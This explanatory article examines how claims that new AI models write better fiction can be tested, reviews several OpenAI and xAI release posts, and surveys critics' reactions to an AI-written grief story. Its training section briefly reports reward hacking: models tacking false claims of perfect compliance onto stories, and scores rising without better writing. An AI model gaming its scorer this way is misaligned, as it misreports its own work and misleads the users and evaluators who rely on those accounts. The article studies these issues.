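# Do New AI Models Write Better Fiction? Lab Claims of 2025 and 2026 and Independent Judgments of Them

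## How a claim that a model writes better can be tested

Large language models are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. The companies that build them bring out new versions every few months, each with a release post in which the company describes what the model does better. Much of the post is usually about mathematics and programming, but in 2025 and 2026 several companies added claims about fiction.

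In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a short story about AI and grief on X and wrote of being "really struck by something written by AI". The literary scholar Stefan Iversen later read the post and the story aloud on the podcast Project Narrative (2025). OpenAI had neither named nor released the model, as The Week reported in *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*, so the public had only the story and Altman's opinion of it, and could not ask the model for another. Testing whether a model writes better requires specifying what its writing is compared with and who judges it.

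### Why a story has no answer key

OpenAI made a very different kind of claim in September 2026. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, found by AI agents, that the equations describing how fluids flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Anyone can run that check without having to trust OpenAI, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. People must still confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians wanted proved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

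Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so even in mathematics readers have to judge whether it is well written. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was using AI on closely related equations, told colleagues in a public statement that the first AI-written proof he received was "the most horrendous I have ever read". But by late August he and his collaborator had a proof that passed in Lean.

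Programs, like proofs, can be checked, since a programmer can run them on inputs with known answers and count the failures. Companies use such checks when they train models. A model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and in what style. Some of it is imitation of good examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Companies train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before answering.

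The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, and a fixed rule compared it with the correct answer. In programming, software ran the model's code against test cases. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. With rewards only for correctness and format, an early version's score on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

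No such rule exists for a short story. For general requests, DeepSeek used a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses a judge would prefer. The judge was another language model, which compared each pair of responses four times. DeepSeek applied the preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could teach the model to raise its score without improving its answers. The company wrote that dependable reward models are "difficult to construct" for tasks such as writing.

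*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of that exploitation. Models that had learned from human preferences often ended a piece of creative writing with a long explanation of how perfectly it met the request, even when it did not. A model's score can rise because the model has learned what its scorer rewards. If the company then evaluates the model for a release post with a scorer that rewards similar things, the second score will rise too.

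Anyone can check whether a story meets some of a prompt's requirements, such as a length of 500 words or the inclusion of a lighthouse. The training method in *RLMR* (2025) assesses these requirements separately from quality. One language model draws up a checklist of them and passes a story only if it meets them all. A separate reward model grades quality. It was trained on 200,000 cases in which people had picked the better of two responses, so its grades reflect people's preferences.

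Readers can judge fiction differently without their judgments being arbitrary. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) accept that two authors can answer one prompt with different and equally valid stories, but they also cite psychological research in which expert writers agreed closely when they ranked poetry and prose. If tastes overlap that much, a claim that a model writes better fiction can be tested, but the result will always depend on who the judges are and which texts they read.

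### Scores, pairs and ratings

Two common ways to collect such judgments are rubric scores and pairwise comparisons. A rubric score combines a text's marks on a fixed list of criteria, such as plot, character and style. In a pairwise comparison, a judge picks the better of two texts without grading either.

Rubrics give more detail about a story, but they can't separate stories that all get the top mark. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people grade 100 human stories and 100 AI stories on 11 dimensions, with a top mark of five. They gave the same task to an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of a person. People's average marks for the AI stories ranged from about 3.1 to 3.6. The LLM judge gave every AI story a five on six of the 11 dimensions, including originality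 and overall creativity. The AI stories came from five models, and the judge's marks on those six dimensions could not have been used to rank those models.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge must choose the better of two stories, so there is no maximum score for both to reach. Jia and colleagues consider this method more robust for subjective work and closer to how people judge. However, one story wins even when both are dull. LLM judges also don't always choose as people do. The best ready-made judge that Fein and colleagues tested agreed with human preferences 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choice.

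An Elo rating condenses many pairwise comparisons into one number per model. The method comes from chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A's text is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If a new model leads its predecessor by 31 points, its expected share of wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−31/400)), or about 0.544. Judges should therefore prefer the new model in about 54 comparisons out of 100. A lead of 100 points would raise that number to 64, and a lead of 200 points would raise it to 76.

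This formula uses only the difference between two models' ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change no prediction. A high rating therefore does not show that the prose is good, and ratings from separate leaderboards are not comparable. A small lead is also weak evidence unless it is based on many votes. If two models were equally good, 100 independent votes would typically miss an even split by about five votes either way, so chance could easily produce a result of 54 to 46. At that ratio, it takes several hundred votes to make chance an unlikely explanation by the usual statistical standard.

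A single rating can also hide disagreement between groups of voters. Suppose nine voters in ten are general readers who pick the new model 58% of the time, and the tenth is a trained writer who picks it 20% of the time. The new model still wins 54% of the votes and keeps roughly its 31-point lead, even though trained writers would consider it clearly worse than the old one.

### Better than what?

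The claim in a release post that a new model writes better most plainly means that it writes better than the company's previous model. Testing this requires giving both models the same prompts. Even an excellent story from the new model is not enough, because the old model might have done as well with the same request. A higher benchmark score is not enough either if the judge or the instructions changed between the two releases.

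Whether a model writes better than its rivals is a separate question from whether it writes better than its predecessor. Testing it requires the rivals' current versions, comparable settings and one shared pool of judges, and the result holds only until a competitor releases a new model. A model can improve greatly on its predecessor and still rank behind its rivals, and a company whose old model already ranked first could in principle keep that position with a new one that writes no better.

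The boldest claim is that a model writes as well as professional writers. Testing it requires professionals who write from the same brief as the model, and the result depends heavily on who writes and who judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) compares six earlier studies on both points. AI came out ahead in two, where ordinary readers judged it against average writers in one and canonical authors in the other. It lost in the two studies where literary experts judged it against professionals. When writing students compared AI stories with other students' work, they rated the two about equal.

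A serious test of this claim gives models and skilled writers the same task and asks readers which results they prefer. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three AI models with 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programs. Each wrote original excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a given acclaimed author. When the models worked from a prompt alone, MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while college-educated general readers favored the AI ones for writing quality. MFA-trained readers preferred the AI excerpts only after the researchers had further trained a model on a single author's complete works. That last result applies to the specially trained versions, not to the products companies release. Because the study compared models with people rather than with earlier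 models, it also does not show whether any release improved on the last.

### A fair test of a new model against the old one

The study's design would still work well for testing a release post's claim, with the old model in place of the human writers. Both models should get the same prompts, the same length limit and the same allowance for reasoning before they answer. Someone outside the company should write the prompts and finalize them before seeing any output. The test should use many prompts across several kinds of fiction, because a model might have improved at stories about storytelling but not at comic dialogue.

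Each model should then answer each prompt several times, and the testers should keep every answer or draw from them at random. A model produces a different story on each run, and picking the best one changes the result. Fein and colleagues generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with two OpenAI models, had a reward model choose the best and worst for each prompt, and showed the pairs to people. People preferred the chosen best 57% of the time and the chosen worst 41%. Some of that gap may reflect a difference between the two models. Even so, it is larger than the 54-to-46 gap in the Elo example, so selection could make models that had not improved appear to have improved by that much.

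The comparison should be blind, meaning that judges are not told who or what wrote each text. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 writers after revealing that some of the excerpts they had preferred came from AI. Learning this led some of them to question the standards they had just applied. A judge who knows which story comes from the new model can likewise be influenced by excitement or suspicion.

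Even with the names removed, the order in which texts appear can influence a judge. Jia and colleagues found that one Claude model gave the higher score to the first text in a pair about 60% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues randomized the order on every trial, partly for this reason, and a test with LLM judges can run each pair in both orders. Length can also bias a comparison. In the Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues collected, the more popular story in a pair was the longer one 65% of the time, so they discarded some pairs to even this out.

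Who should judge depends on what the company claims. Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected written reasons along with the judges' choices. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, while expert judges wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences contributed to the whole. Marco and colleagues found a similar divide when they fitted a statistical model to each of 101 readers' preferences across 1,471 stories. One cluster, mainly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mainly experts, gave most weight to how themes develop and feelings shift. A test of literary depth therefore needs readers who look for it. General readers can support a different but legitimate claim, that more people enjoy the new model's stories, provided the testers report the two groups separately.

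The results should also include how much the judges agreed. Researchers often measure this with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In their comparison of human writers with prompted models, Chakrabarty and colleagues reported a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. The general readers as a group still clearly preferred the AI excerpts, but they agreed little about which ones, so their votes are much better evidence of average taste than of the quality of any single story.

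Judges may disagree because they are careless or because their tastes differ, and having some of them reread the same pair after a few weeks would help show which. Repeated judgments by one person also provide less information than the same number from different people. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgments from 544 readers and adjusted their statistics to account for this. They also registered their questions and analysis in advance, which limits the ability to search for a flattering result. A company comparing two of its own models could do the same before any stories are written.

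## What the labs claimed and what support they gave

Between February 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made claims about creative writing in several release posts, including OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) and *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), and xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). Altman's post about the grief story came between the GPT‑4.5 and GPT‑5 posts.

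| Model and date | Company | Wording | Support | Better than what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | OpenAI | "stronger aesthetic intuition and creativity" | Votes by human testers | Its predecessor |
| Unnamed model, March 2025 | OpenAI | "really struck by something written by AI" | One story | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | "compelling, resonant writing with literary depth and rhythm" | Chosen samples | Its predecessors and, in one phrase, its rivals |
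| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | xAI | "exceptionally capable in creative, emotional, and collaborative interactions" | A benchmark, a chosen sample, and votes on requests of all kinds | Its predecessor and its rivals |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | OpenAI | "resonant, imaginative, and immersive prose" | One pair of poems | Its predecessor |

Neither company claimed in these posts that its model writes fiction as well as professionals do. OpenAI did make that kind of claim about other work. It wrote that GPT-5 was as good as experts or better in about half the cases on an internal test of tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering.

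OpenAI's claims are also mostly about helping a person write. It described GPT-5 as a "writing collaborator" and GPT-5.3 Instant as a "stronger writing partner". The most direct test of such a claim would be to give some writers the old model and others the new one, then compare their finished drafts. In the samples OpenAI published, the models instead wrote alone from a two-sentence prompt.

### Testers' votes on GPT-4.5

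Of the OpenAI models in the table, only GPT-4.5 was released with a figure for creative work. OpenAI had human testers compare the model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an earlier model, and the testers preferred GPT-4.5 on 56.8% of creative queries, 57.0% of everyday queries and 63.2% of professional ones, according to the labels in DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*, a summary of the model's results.

On the Elo scale, 56.8% corresponds to a lead of about 48 points and 63.2% to a lead of about 94. By this measure, the gain on creative queries was the smallest of the three and about half the gain on professional ones.

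OpenAI did not state in the post how many queries the testers judged, who the testers were, or whether they knew which model wrote each answer. At this margin, it would take about 210 independent votes to make chance an unlikely explanation for the result.

OpenAI did not define "creative" in the post either. A request for a short story would presumably count, but so might a request for party themes or a product name. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, a technical document released with the model, is a little more specific, stating that the model "excels at helping users with their creative writing and design". The evidence beside that sentence is internal testers' description of the model as "warm, intuitive, and natural", which fits its conversation better than its fiction.

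An informal public test favored GPT-4o. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had early access to GPT-4.5, posted pairs of outputs from the two models and asked people to vote. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). This is weak evidence against OpenAI's figure, because a model with a 56.8% chance of winning each round would still lose at least four out of five about one time in nine. Five examples are too few to show which of two similar models people prefer, and OpenAI gave even fewer in its later posts.

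### Chosen samples for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five months after Altman praised the unnamed model's story. GPT-5 may have been the same model, but when the online publication Every reissued Purohit's *Can AI Write Creatively?* (2025) that month, the introduction said this was still unclear.

OpenAI made a broader claim for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The first paragraph of the release post credited the model with "state-of-the-art performance across coding, math, writing, health, visual perception, and more". This means that GPT-5 matched or beat rival models as well as OpenAI's earlier ones. Further down, where OpenAI discussed its evaluations, it again named math, coding, visual perception and health, but not writing. It reported 94.6% on a mathematics competition, 74.9% on a set of real programming tasks and 46.2% on the hard version of HealthBench, a test of answers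 to health questions. The results in the text include no score for fiction, poetry or prose style.

The lack of an answer key does not fully explain this. Answers to health questions can also be good in different ways, and OpenAI had dealt with that by having physicians define the criteria for HealthBench. It had also asked outside experts to compare two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 practical prompts, and 67.8% of the time they preferred the version that reasons for longer. Either method would work for short stories, with editors or novelists as the experts.

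Part of the claim was close to checkable. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was more reliable at "sustaining unrhymed iambic pentameter", the five-beat meter Shakespeare used in most of his plays. Readers can count how many lines in 100 poems clearly break the meter, even if they disagree about the rhythm of some lines. In the post, OpenAI gave no such count for GPT-5 or any earlier model.

OpenAI offered side-by-side samples instead. Its *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), a Chinese-language edition of the post, includes a pair in English. The prompt asks for a short, emotionally affecting poem about a widow in Kyoto who keeps finding her late husband's socks in strange places. GPT-4o produced three rhymed four-line stanzas, and GPT-5 produced unrhymed verse in which the widow hangs the socks on a bamboo pole. OpenAI judged that GPT-5's poem had the stronger ending and more striking images, while GPT-4o's was predictable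 in form and stated the widow's feelings too directly.

OpenAI explains in a footnote to the samples that it took the better of two answers to the prompt, one from GPT-4o and one from its reasoning model o3. That choice favored the older models, but OpenAI did not say how many poems GPT-5 wrote before the company picked this one, or how many prompts it tried. Selection alone can produce a preference, as Fein and colleagues' experiment with 64 stories per prompt suggests. OpenAI also judged the poems itself, with a commercial interest in the result and knowing which model had written each one.

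GPT-4.5 was not among the candidates for the older model in the comparison, although OpenAI had promoted it for writing and design less than six months before GPT-5 replaced it, along with GPT-4o and o3, in ChatGPT. A reader who agreed with OpenAI about the sock poems and a hundred more such pairs would have good reason to think that GPT-5 writes better poems than GPT-4o, but would not know whether it writes better ones than GPT-4.5.

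Fortune (2025) passed on the claim under the heading "A better writer", attributing it to OpenAI and mentioning the samples.

### Three numbers for Grok 4.1

xAI gave far more numbers when it released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025. Three of them could look like evidence about creative writing, but only one measures it.

The first is a preference rate of 64.78%, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 106 points. From November 1 to 14, xAI quietly sent a growing share of its users' requests to early versions of Grok 4.1 and ran pairwise comparisons with the model it was replacing. This is in several ways the best-designed comparison in any of the posts, because it was blind and tested the new model against the old one on real users' requests. However, the rate covers requests of all kinds, and xAI did not report a separate one for stories or poems. The post's examples include a reply to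 someone who misses a cat and a list of sights in San Francisco. A model could win 65% of all comparisons by improving at tasks like these while its fiction stayed the same or became worse.

The second number is a rating of 1483 on Text Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It belongs to the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers, and it is also an overall rating for requests of many kinds. xAI called the model's 31-point lead over the best competitor "a commanding margin", but a lead of that size means winning only about 54 comparisons in 100. Google released Gemini 3 a few hours later with a higher rating of 1501, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

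The improvement on the previous Grok was much larger. xAI reported that Grok 4 had ranked 33rd overall on the same leaderboard, while the two versions of Grok 4.1 took first and second place. This supports the claim that the new model was better than the old one in general, but again the overall rankings don't separate out creative work.

Only the third number is about writing. Creative Writing v3 is a benchmark in which a model answers 32 writing prompts three times each and a language model judges the 96 results. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1's reasoning version scored 1721.9, about 600 points more than earlier Grok models. It came second to Polaris Alpha, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These results, on a writing benchmark xAI chose, support a claim that Grok 4.1 outperforms earlier Grok models but not a claim that it leads the field.

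The 1721.9 and the 1483 come from separate leaderboards and cannot be compared. Under the ordinary Elo formula, a 600-point gain would mean that the judge preferred the new model's writing to an older Grok's about 97 times in 100. The benchmark rescales its ratings, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests a far more lopsided result than the 65 in 100 from live traffic. Grok may have improved more at fiction than at other tasks, or the language model that judged the benchmark may have rated the new style higher than people did. xAI's post included no human votes on creative writing that could show which explanation is right.

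xAI wrote that it had used reinforcement learning to improve Grok 4.1's style and personality, with advanced reasoning models scoring its answers. If the benchmark's judge scores writing much as those models do, the training could have raised Grok 4.1's score without making its stories better for human readers. xAI did not name the models, so outsiders cannot check how similar they were to the judge.

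At release, the score was also not yet on the benchmark's public leaderboard. xAI wrote that it was working with the benchmark's author or authors to add it.

The post's creative sample is as short as OpenAI's poems. xAI asked for a "hit X post" in which Grok discovers that it is conscious. The old model produced a cheerful announcement full of emoji and hashtags, and the new one wrote short confessional lines with jokes and a plea to Elon Musk. Many readers would probably prefer the second, but a social media post gives little idea of how either model would handle a scene between two characters.

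### A second poem from OpenAI

OpenAI's next major claim about fiction followed a release that had disappointed people who used ChatGPT for writing. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 with an emphasis on professional work, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. The marketing company Stan Ventures noted that OpenAI emphasized general prose less in the launch materials than it had for GPT-4.5. The following month Altman conceded that OpenAI had "screwed that up", referring to GPT-5.2's writing, and said he hoped future versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026).

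In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to the most-used model in ChatGPT. This time the company mentioned fiction by name, saying the model was better at helping people produce "resonant, imaginative, and immersive prose", whether they were starting a story or polishing a passage.

OpenAI supported the claim with one pair of poems. It reused its prompt from the Kyoto widow example, "a short poem that makes an emotional impact", but changed the subject to a mailman in Philadelphia on his last day before retirement. In GPT-5.2 Instant's poem, the mailman's hands tremble at the final doorstep, and the poem explains that they tremble "from the tenderness of leaving". GPT-5.3 Instant's poem uses small details, such as a chipped blue rail and a dog at a gate, and ends with the lid of a mailbox closing, followed by a mailbox emoji. OpenAI called the new poem "more lived-in, specific,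 and structurally controlled" and praised its ending for not explaining the emotion.

OpenAI had made almost the same criticism of GPT-4o seven months earlier, when it faulted the older model's poem for stating the widow's grief outright. GPT-5 had supposedly moved past that habit, yet GPT-5.2 Instant showed it again. The later model may have regressed, or all these models may sometimes explain their characters' feelings, and one poem from each is too little evidence to tell which. A poem also shows little about a model's prose fiction, which requires dialogue, plot and control over many pages.

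At the start of the post, OpenAI gave a reason for relying on examples, writing that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". That is true, and a poor benchmark could be worse than none. But human readers can judge such qualities, and OpenAI had reported human preferences for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. In the post with the examples, it also gave four percentages for the reduction in factual errors.

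The larger problem is that the post compares GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.2 Instant. By Altman's account, GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5, so a new model could improve on it without matching GPT-4.5, which was already a year old. Altman was speaking of GPT-5.2 in general, and the Instant version may not have had the same faults. Still, he had set GPT-4.5 as the standard to beat, and OpenAI left it out of the writing comparisons for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Instant. A series of claims that each model writes better than the last would show steady progress only if no release had been worse than the one before it.

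### From fiction to documents

OpenAI's later posts of 2026 have much less to do with fiction. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026), the company promised more focused answers, tighter formatting and fewer factual errors. The post mentions writing only in lists of things people do with ChatGPT, alongside planning, research and coding. Its example of a better answer is a shorter reply about whether it will rain during a bike ride.

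The following month, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra*, a long post about its new flagship model. The post mainly covers computer use, professional work, programming, science and security. Its claims about writing concern office work. OpenAI says the model produces "clear, well-structured documents" that follow a customer's templates, and slides that make their points concisely. A customer at the software company Cognition praised the model's writing because its test reports were "clearer and more concise". None of the nine tables of results at the end of the post includes a measure of fiction or literary style.

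OpenAI took the same approach in November in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, under the heading "A new standard for professional work". Its sections cover professional documents, computer use, web design, code and cybersecurity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarized the writing claim as being that the models produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that more closely follow users' templates and the conventions of users' fields.

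The change began earlier, in the GPT-5 post, where OpenAI went directly from iambic pentameter to the claim that better writing would help people with "reports, emails, memos, and more". By late 2026, OpenAI emphasized only these practical uses when it discussed writing.

Some of the difference may reflect the product each post described. GPT-5.3 Instant was a model for everyday conversation, while OpenAI presented the Astra models as tools for complex work, so the company would naturally talk about spreadsheets. The August update to GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairer comparison because it was also for ordinary use of ChatGPT, and OpenAI made no claim about fiction for that update either.

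Anthropic made no claim about fiction or prose style in the text of its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5. The announcement covered software engineering, financial analysis, vision, long tasks and biology. One announcement is not enough to tell whether Anthropic's claims had changed over time, and OpenAI's posts are not evidence of what Google or the Chinese companies said about their own models.

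Anthropic did, however, describe the kind of test that a claim about fiction needs. Its scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses from Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, with hypotheses from earlier Opus models. Without knowing which model had produced which, they preferred Mythos 5's about 80% of the time. Like a story, a new hypothesis can be good in many ways and has no answer key. Anthropic could run the same comparison with experienced fiction editors judging short stories.

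After March 2026, OpenAI made fewer explicit claims about fiction, and its claims about writing shifted toward clear professional documents. In the later posts, the company did not explain the change. Altman's explanation for GPT-5.2, that OpenAI had put technical abilities first, was about how that model was made, not what the company chose to advertise nine months later. The drop in claims is not evidence that the newer models write worse fiction, any more than the earlier praise was evidence that GPT-5 wrote better fiction than GPT-4.5.

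## How writers and critics read OpenAI's story about grief

On March 11, 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "trained a new model that is good at creative writing" and that it "got the vibe of metafiction so right". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. He said he was not sure how or when the model would come out. The post included his prompt, "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief", and the model's answer of about 1,170 words. It had more than six million views within a week, according to Scale, a company that sells training data to AI developers.

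Novelists, critics and scholars of narrative soon published their opinions of the story. Their reasons are more useful than their verdicts, because some reasons are about this story and others would apply to anything a language model wrote.

### What happens in the story

The narrator is a chatbot that addresses the reader as "you". It begins by admitting that it has instructions to follow, then invents a woman named Mila, choosing the name because of the images that usually appear with it in the training data. Mila has lost a man named Kai. She gives the chatbot his old texts and emails so that it can answer as he would have, and she keeps coming back for months. She asks, for example, what he would say about the marigolds, which he always planted too early.

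The narrator often breaks off to remind the reader that there is no Mila, no Kai and no marigolds, only a prompt. It mentions scenes that "a proper storyteller" would set, but doesn't set them. Mila visits less and less, then stops without a goodbye. Engineers update the chatbot, which loses small associations, such as a link between selenium and the taste of rubber bands. The narrator suggests that its own grief may be that it can't keep a loss, because every session starts with no memory of the last. The story closes with the ending the narrator would write to finish "properly", in which a woman opens a window in the rain and the chatbot waves "a machine-shaped hand".

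### Praise and contempt

The British novelist Jeanette Winterson, writing in The Guardian, called the story "beautiful and moving". The technology writer Mathew Ingram quotes some of her reasons in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* Winterson accepted that machines do not feel, but thought people could teach them "what feeling feels like". She found beauty in the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding".

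The novelist Lincoln Michel complained in Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* that Winterson wrote only one half-hearted paragraph about what is in the story and spent the rest on why AI interests her. Her reason has some basis in the text, since the narrator dwells on what it cannot feel. But OpenAI's prompt asked for a story about AI and grief, and most competent answers would dwell on what an AI cannot feel.

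The American novelist Dave Eggers told The San Francisco Standard that AI "can cut and paste text stolen from the internet" and that the result is "pastiche garbage". In the remarks Ingram quotes, Eggers objects to how companies build the models, an objection that would apply however good the story was. He doesn't mention any of its sentences, characters or scenes.

Other writers had the same grievance. The Decoder noted in *OpenAI has trained a language model specifically for creative writing* that numerous authors were suing OpenAI at the time for allegedly training models on their books without permission. Ingram, who believes such training is legal, liked the story. He may have been a kinder reader because he did not share the grievance.

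Resentment over training data can also affect how a critic assigns credit for a story. The Daily Dot conceded that the story might have "fragments of interesting ideas or decent prose", then correctly pointed out that the model had learned from human writers. But a critic who credits the training data for the good lines and blames the model for the bad ones has decided in advance that no story could count in the model's favor.

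The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *They Took MY Job?*, objected more to the writing itself. He thought the story tried "far too hard" and presented "all subtext as text", leaving him nothing to infer. He also mocked the choice to show off an AI's writing by asking it to write about AI. He concluded more mildly that AI could not yet write good fiction, but that almost no one else could either.

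Mowshowitz also collected other people's reactions. The software and finance writer Patrick McKenzie found the story "genuinely moving". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who also writes fiction, called it "obvious slop" and, when someone challenged him to do better, wrote his own story from the same prompt. An OpenAI employee known as Roon preferred the AI's version, but admitted to running the company's creative writing project and not being "an objective party". The most lavish review came from Claude 3.7, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and described the story as "a brilliant, self-aware meditation".

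All these readers knew a machine had written the story. Michel wrote that some people dismiss AI writing by reflex, while its fans praise work they would ignore if a person had written it.

### Where the critics agreed about the sentences

Vulture asked the scholar Ezra Feldman whether the story was moving, and Feldman's short answer was no. Feldman also disagreed with Altman about the "vibe of metafiction". Feldman said that mid-20th-century metafiction made readers wonder whether they too might be characters in someone's story, and that OpenAI's story lacked this "philosophical urgency". But Feldman liked several sentences. The technology writer Max Read quoted the interview at length in his newsletter, where he asked for more literary criticism of AI writing and less automatic scorn.

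Max Norman, an editor at the magazine The Drift, supplied some of the comments on the story in its *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"*. He, Feldman and several others commented on the same few phrases, so their opinions can be compared directly.

| Phrase | Liked it | Disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| "They don't tell you what they take" | Feldman, McKenzie, Michel | None of these critics |
| "a democracy of ghosts" | Iversen, Ingram, Norman, Roon | None of these critics |
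| "grief, as I've learned, is a delta" | Feldman | Michel |
| "humming like a server farm at midnight" | Ingram | Feldman, Read, Norman, Iversen |
| "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday" | None of these critics | Ingram, Michel, Norman, Iversen, Scale |

The writers and critics agree far more in this table than in their overall verdicts. Ingram admired the story but found the line about Thursday awkward, and Michel, who thought most of the prose was bad, liked the passage in which engineers prune the chatbot's memory.

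Feldman and Michel disagreed about the "delta" line. Delta is the mathematical symbol for a difference, and the narrator goes on to define grief as the difference between the world before and the world now. Feldman admired how compact the line was. Michel replaced "delta" with its meaning, got "Grief, as I've learned, is a difference", and asked what there was to love.

The story compares the prompt's constraints to a humming server farm. Feldman thought the image was beautiful but "attached to the wrong thing", because constraints have no reason to hum. Ingram agreed that they probably don't have one, but found the image evocative and pointed out that Shakespeare got away with a mixed metaphor when he wrote of taking arms against a sea of troubles. That example shows only that a mixed metaphor can work.

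The critics also found plain contradictions. Norman and Michel both noticed that the narrator gives a heart "at rest" an anxious pulse. The narrator also uses a pronoun to say that pronouns were never meant for it. In one short passage about the prompt, Michel found images from carpentry, tailoring and magic. He compared such writing to lines he and a college friend used to laugh at, which sound deep but have the same effect if their words are swapped around. These complaints are better evidence than a statement that the story is moving or worthless, because anyone can check them against the text.

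The story's most admired phrase, "a democracy of ghosts", appears in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*, whose hero believes "dimly, in a democracy of ghosts". Iversen told Project Narrative that he thought the phrase was original when he first read the story. He still thought it described a language model well, since absent writers in effect vote on the next word. The phrase is well placed, but because it is borrowed, it is weak evidence that the model can invent its own.

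### Why Mila and Kai don't come to life

Michel complained that almost everyone who discussed the story pulled out single lines. He compared this to admiring a broken watch for the shape of one part. Critics were harsher about the characters and plot.

Iversen and the podcast's host, the narrative theorist Jim Phelan, first made the best case they could for the story. They described three levels: Mila and Kai's story, the chatbot's account of it to the reader, and the unseen person who gave the chatbot its instructions. As Mila learns to live with her loss and leaves, the chatbot is left with something like her grief. Iversen thought the text did a fairly decent job of portraying a voice with "all the words in the world, but no existence".

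But the chatbot's grief depends on Mila's, and they found hers unconvincing. Iversen argued that readers must believe in Mila a little before they can be shocked that she is invented, but the narrator presents her as an invention from the moment she appears. Iversen called this "too much meta and too little fiction". The narrator later announces as a twist that someone typed a prompt, but this was clear from the first sentence. Phelan noticed that the story's logic also fails, because a chatbot that forgets everything at each reset could not tell anyone about Mila. Kai also says, with a shrug, that "some things don't mind the cold", referring to flowers that the frost kills.

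Michel thought the story repeated its central idea without developing it. Mila might have stopped coming because she was bored, felt better or had sunk into despair, and any of these reasons could have developed the story. Norman also found that nothing really happens. Read was more generous and thought the story was coherent in structure and concept. The three may not disagree much, since a story can be coherent without developing.

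Several critics compared the author to a student. The story would have impressed Read if a 19-year-old had written it. Michel doubted that a decent literary magazine would pick it out of its unsolicited submissions, and might have guessed that an undergraduate wrote it. Iversen thought the overwriting would be interesting from a young person trying this for the first time. Ingram wrote that OpenAI had "more or less aced the test", but he was testing whether the writing was experimental and evocative, which is a lower bar than publication.

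The critics who read OpenAI's story closely mostly described it as a fluent student exercise with a few good lines. They disagreed about how much credit it deserved, which depends on whether it is compared with the work of students, published authors or earlier models.

The Irish Times opinion piece *OpenAI's short story about grief has critics in floods of tears* (2025) argued that readers should not judge the story as if it had appeared in The Stinging Fly, an Irish literary magazine, because AI stories demand "a new type of literacy". This argument has some merit, and Iversen also wanted readers to ask who had prompted the text and why. But Altman claimed that the model was good at creative writing, and reading the story as creative writing is a fair way to test that claim.

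### How the prompt helped

Altman's prompt made the story's weaknesses easier to forgive. Michel called the prompt a smart choice because the words "AI" and "metafiction" prepare readers for a robotic voice and lead them to look for ideas instead of the scenes, characters and conversations that he thought language models still handled badly. Scale similarly argued that a model writing metafiction can concentrate on itself and its own processes and is "absolved from deep reflection on the 'real' world".

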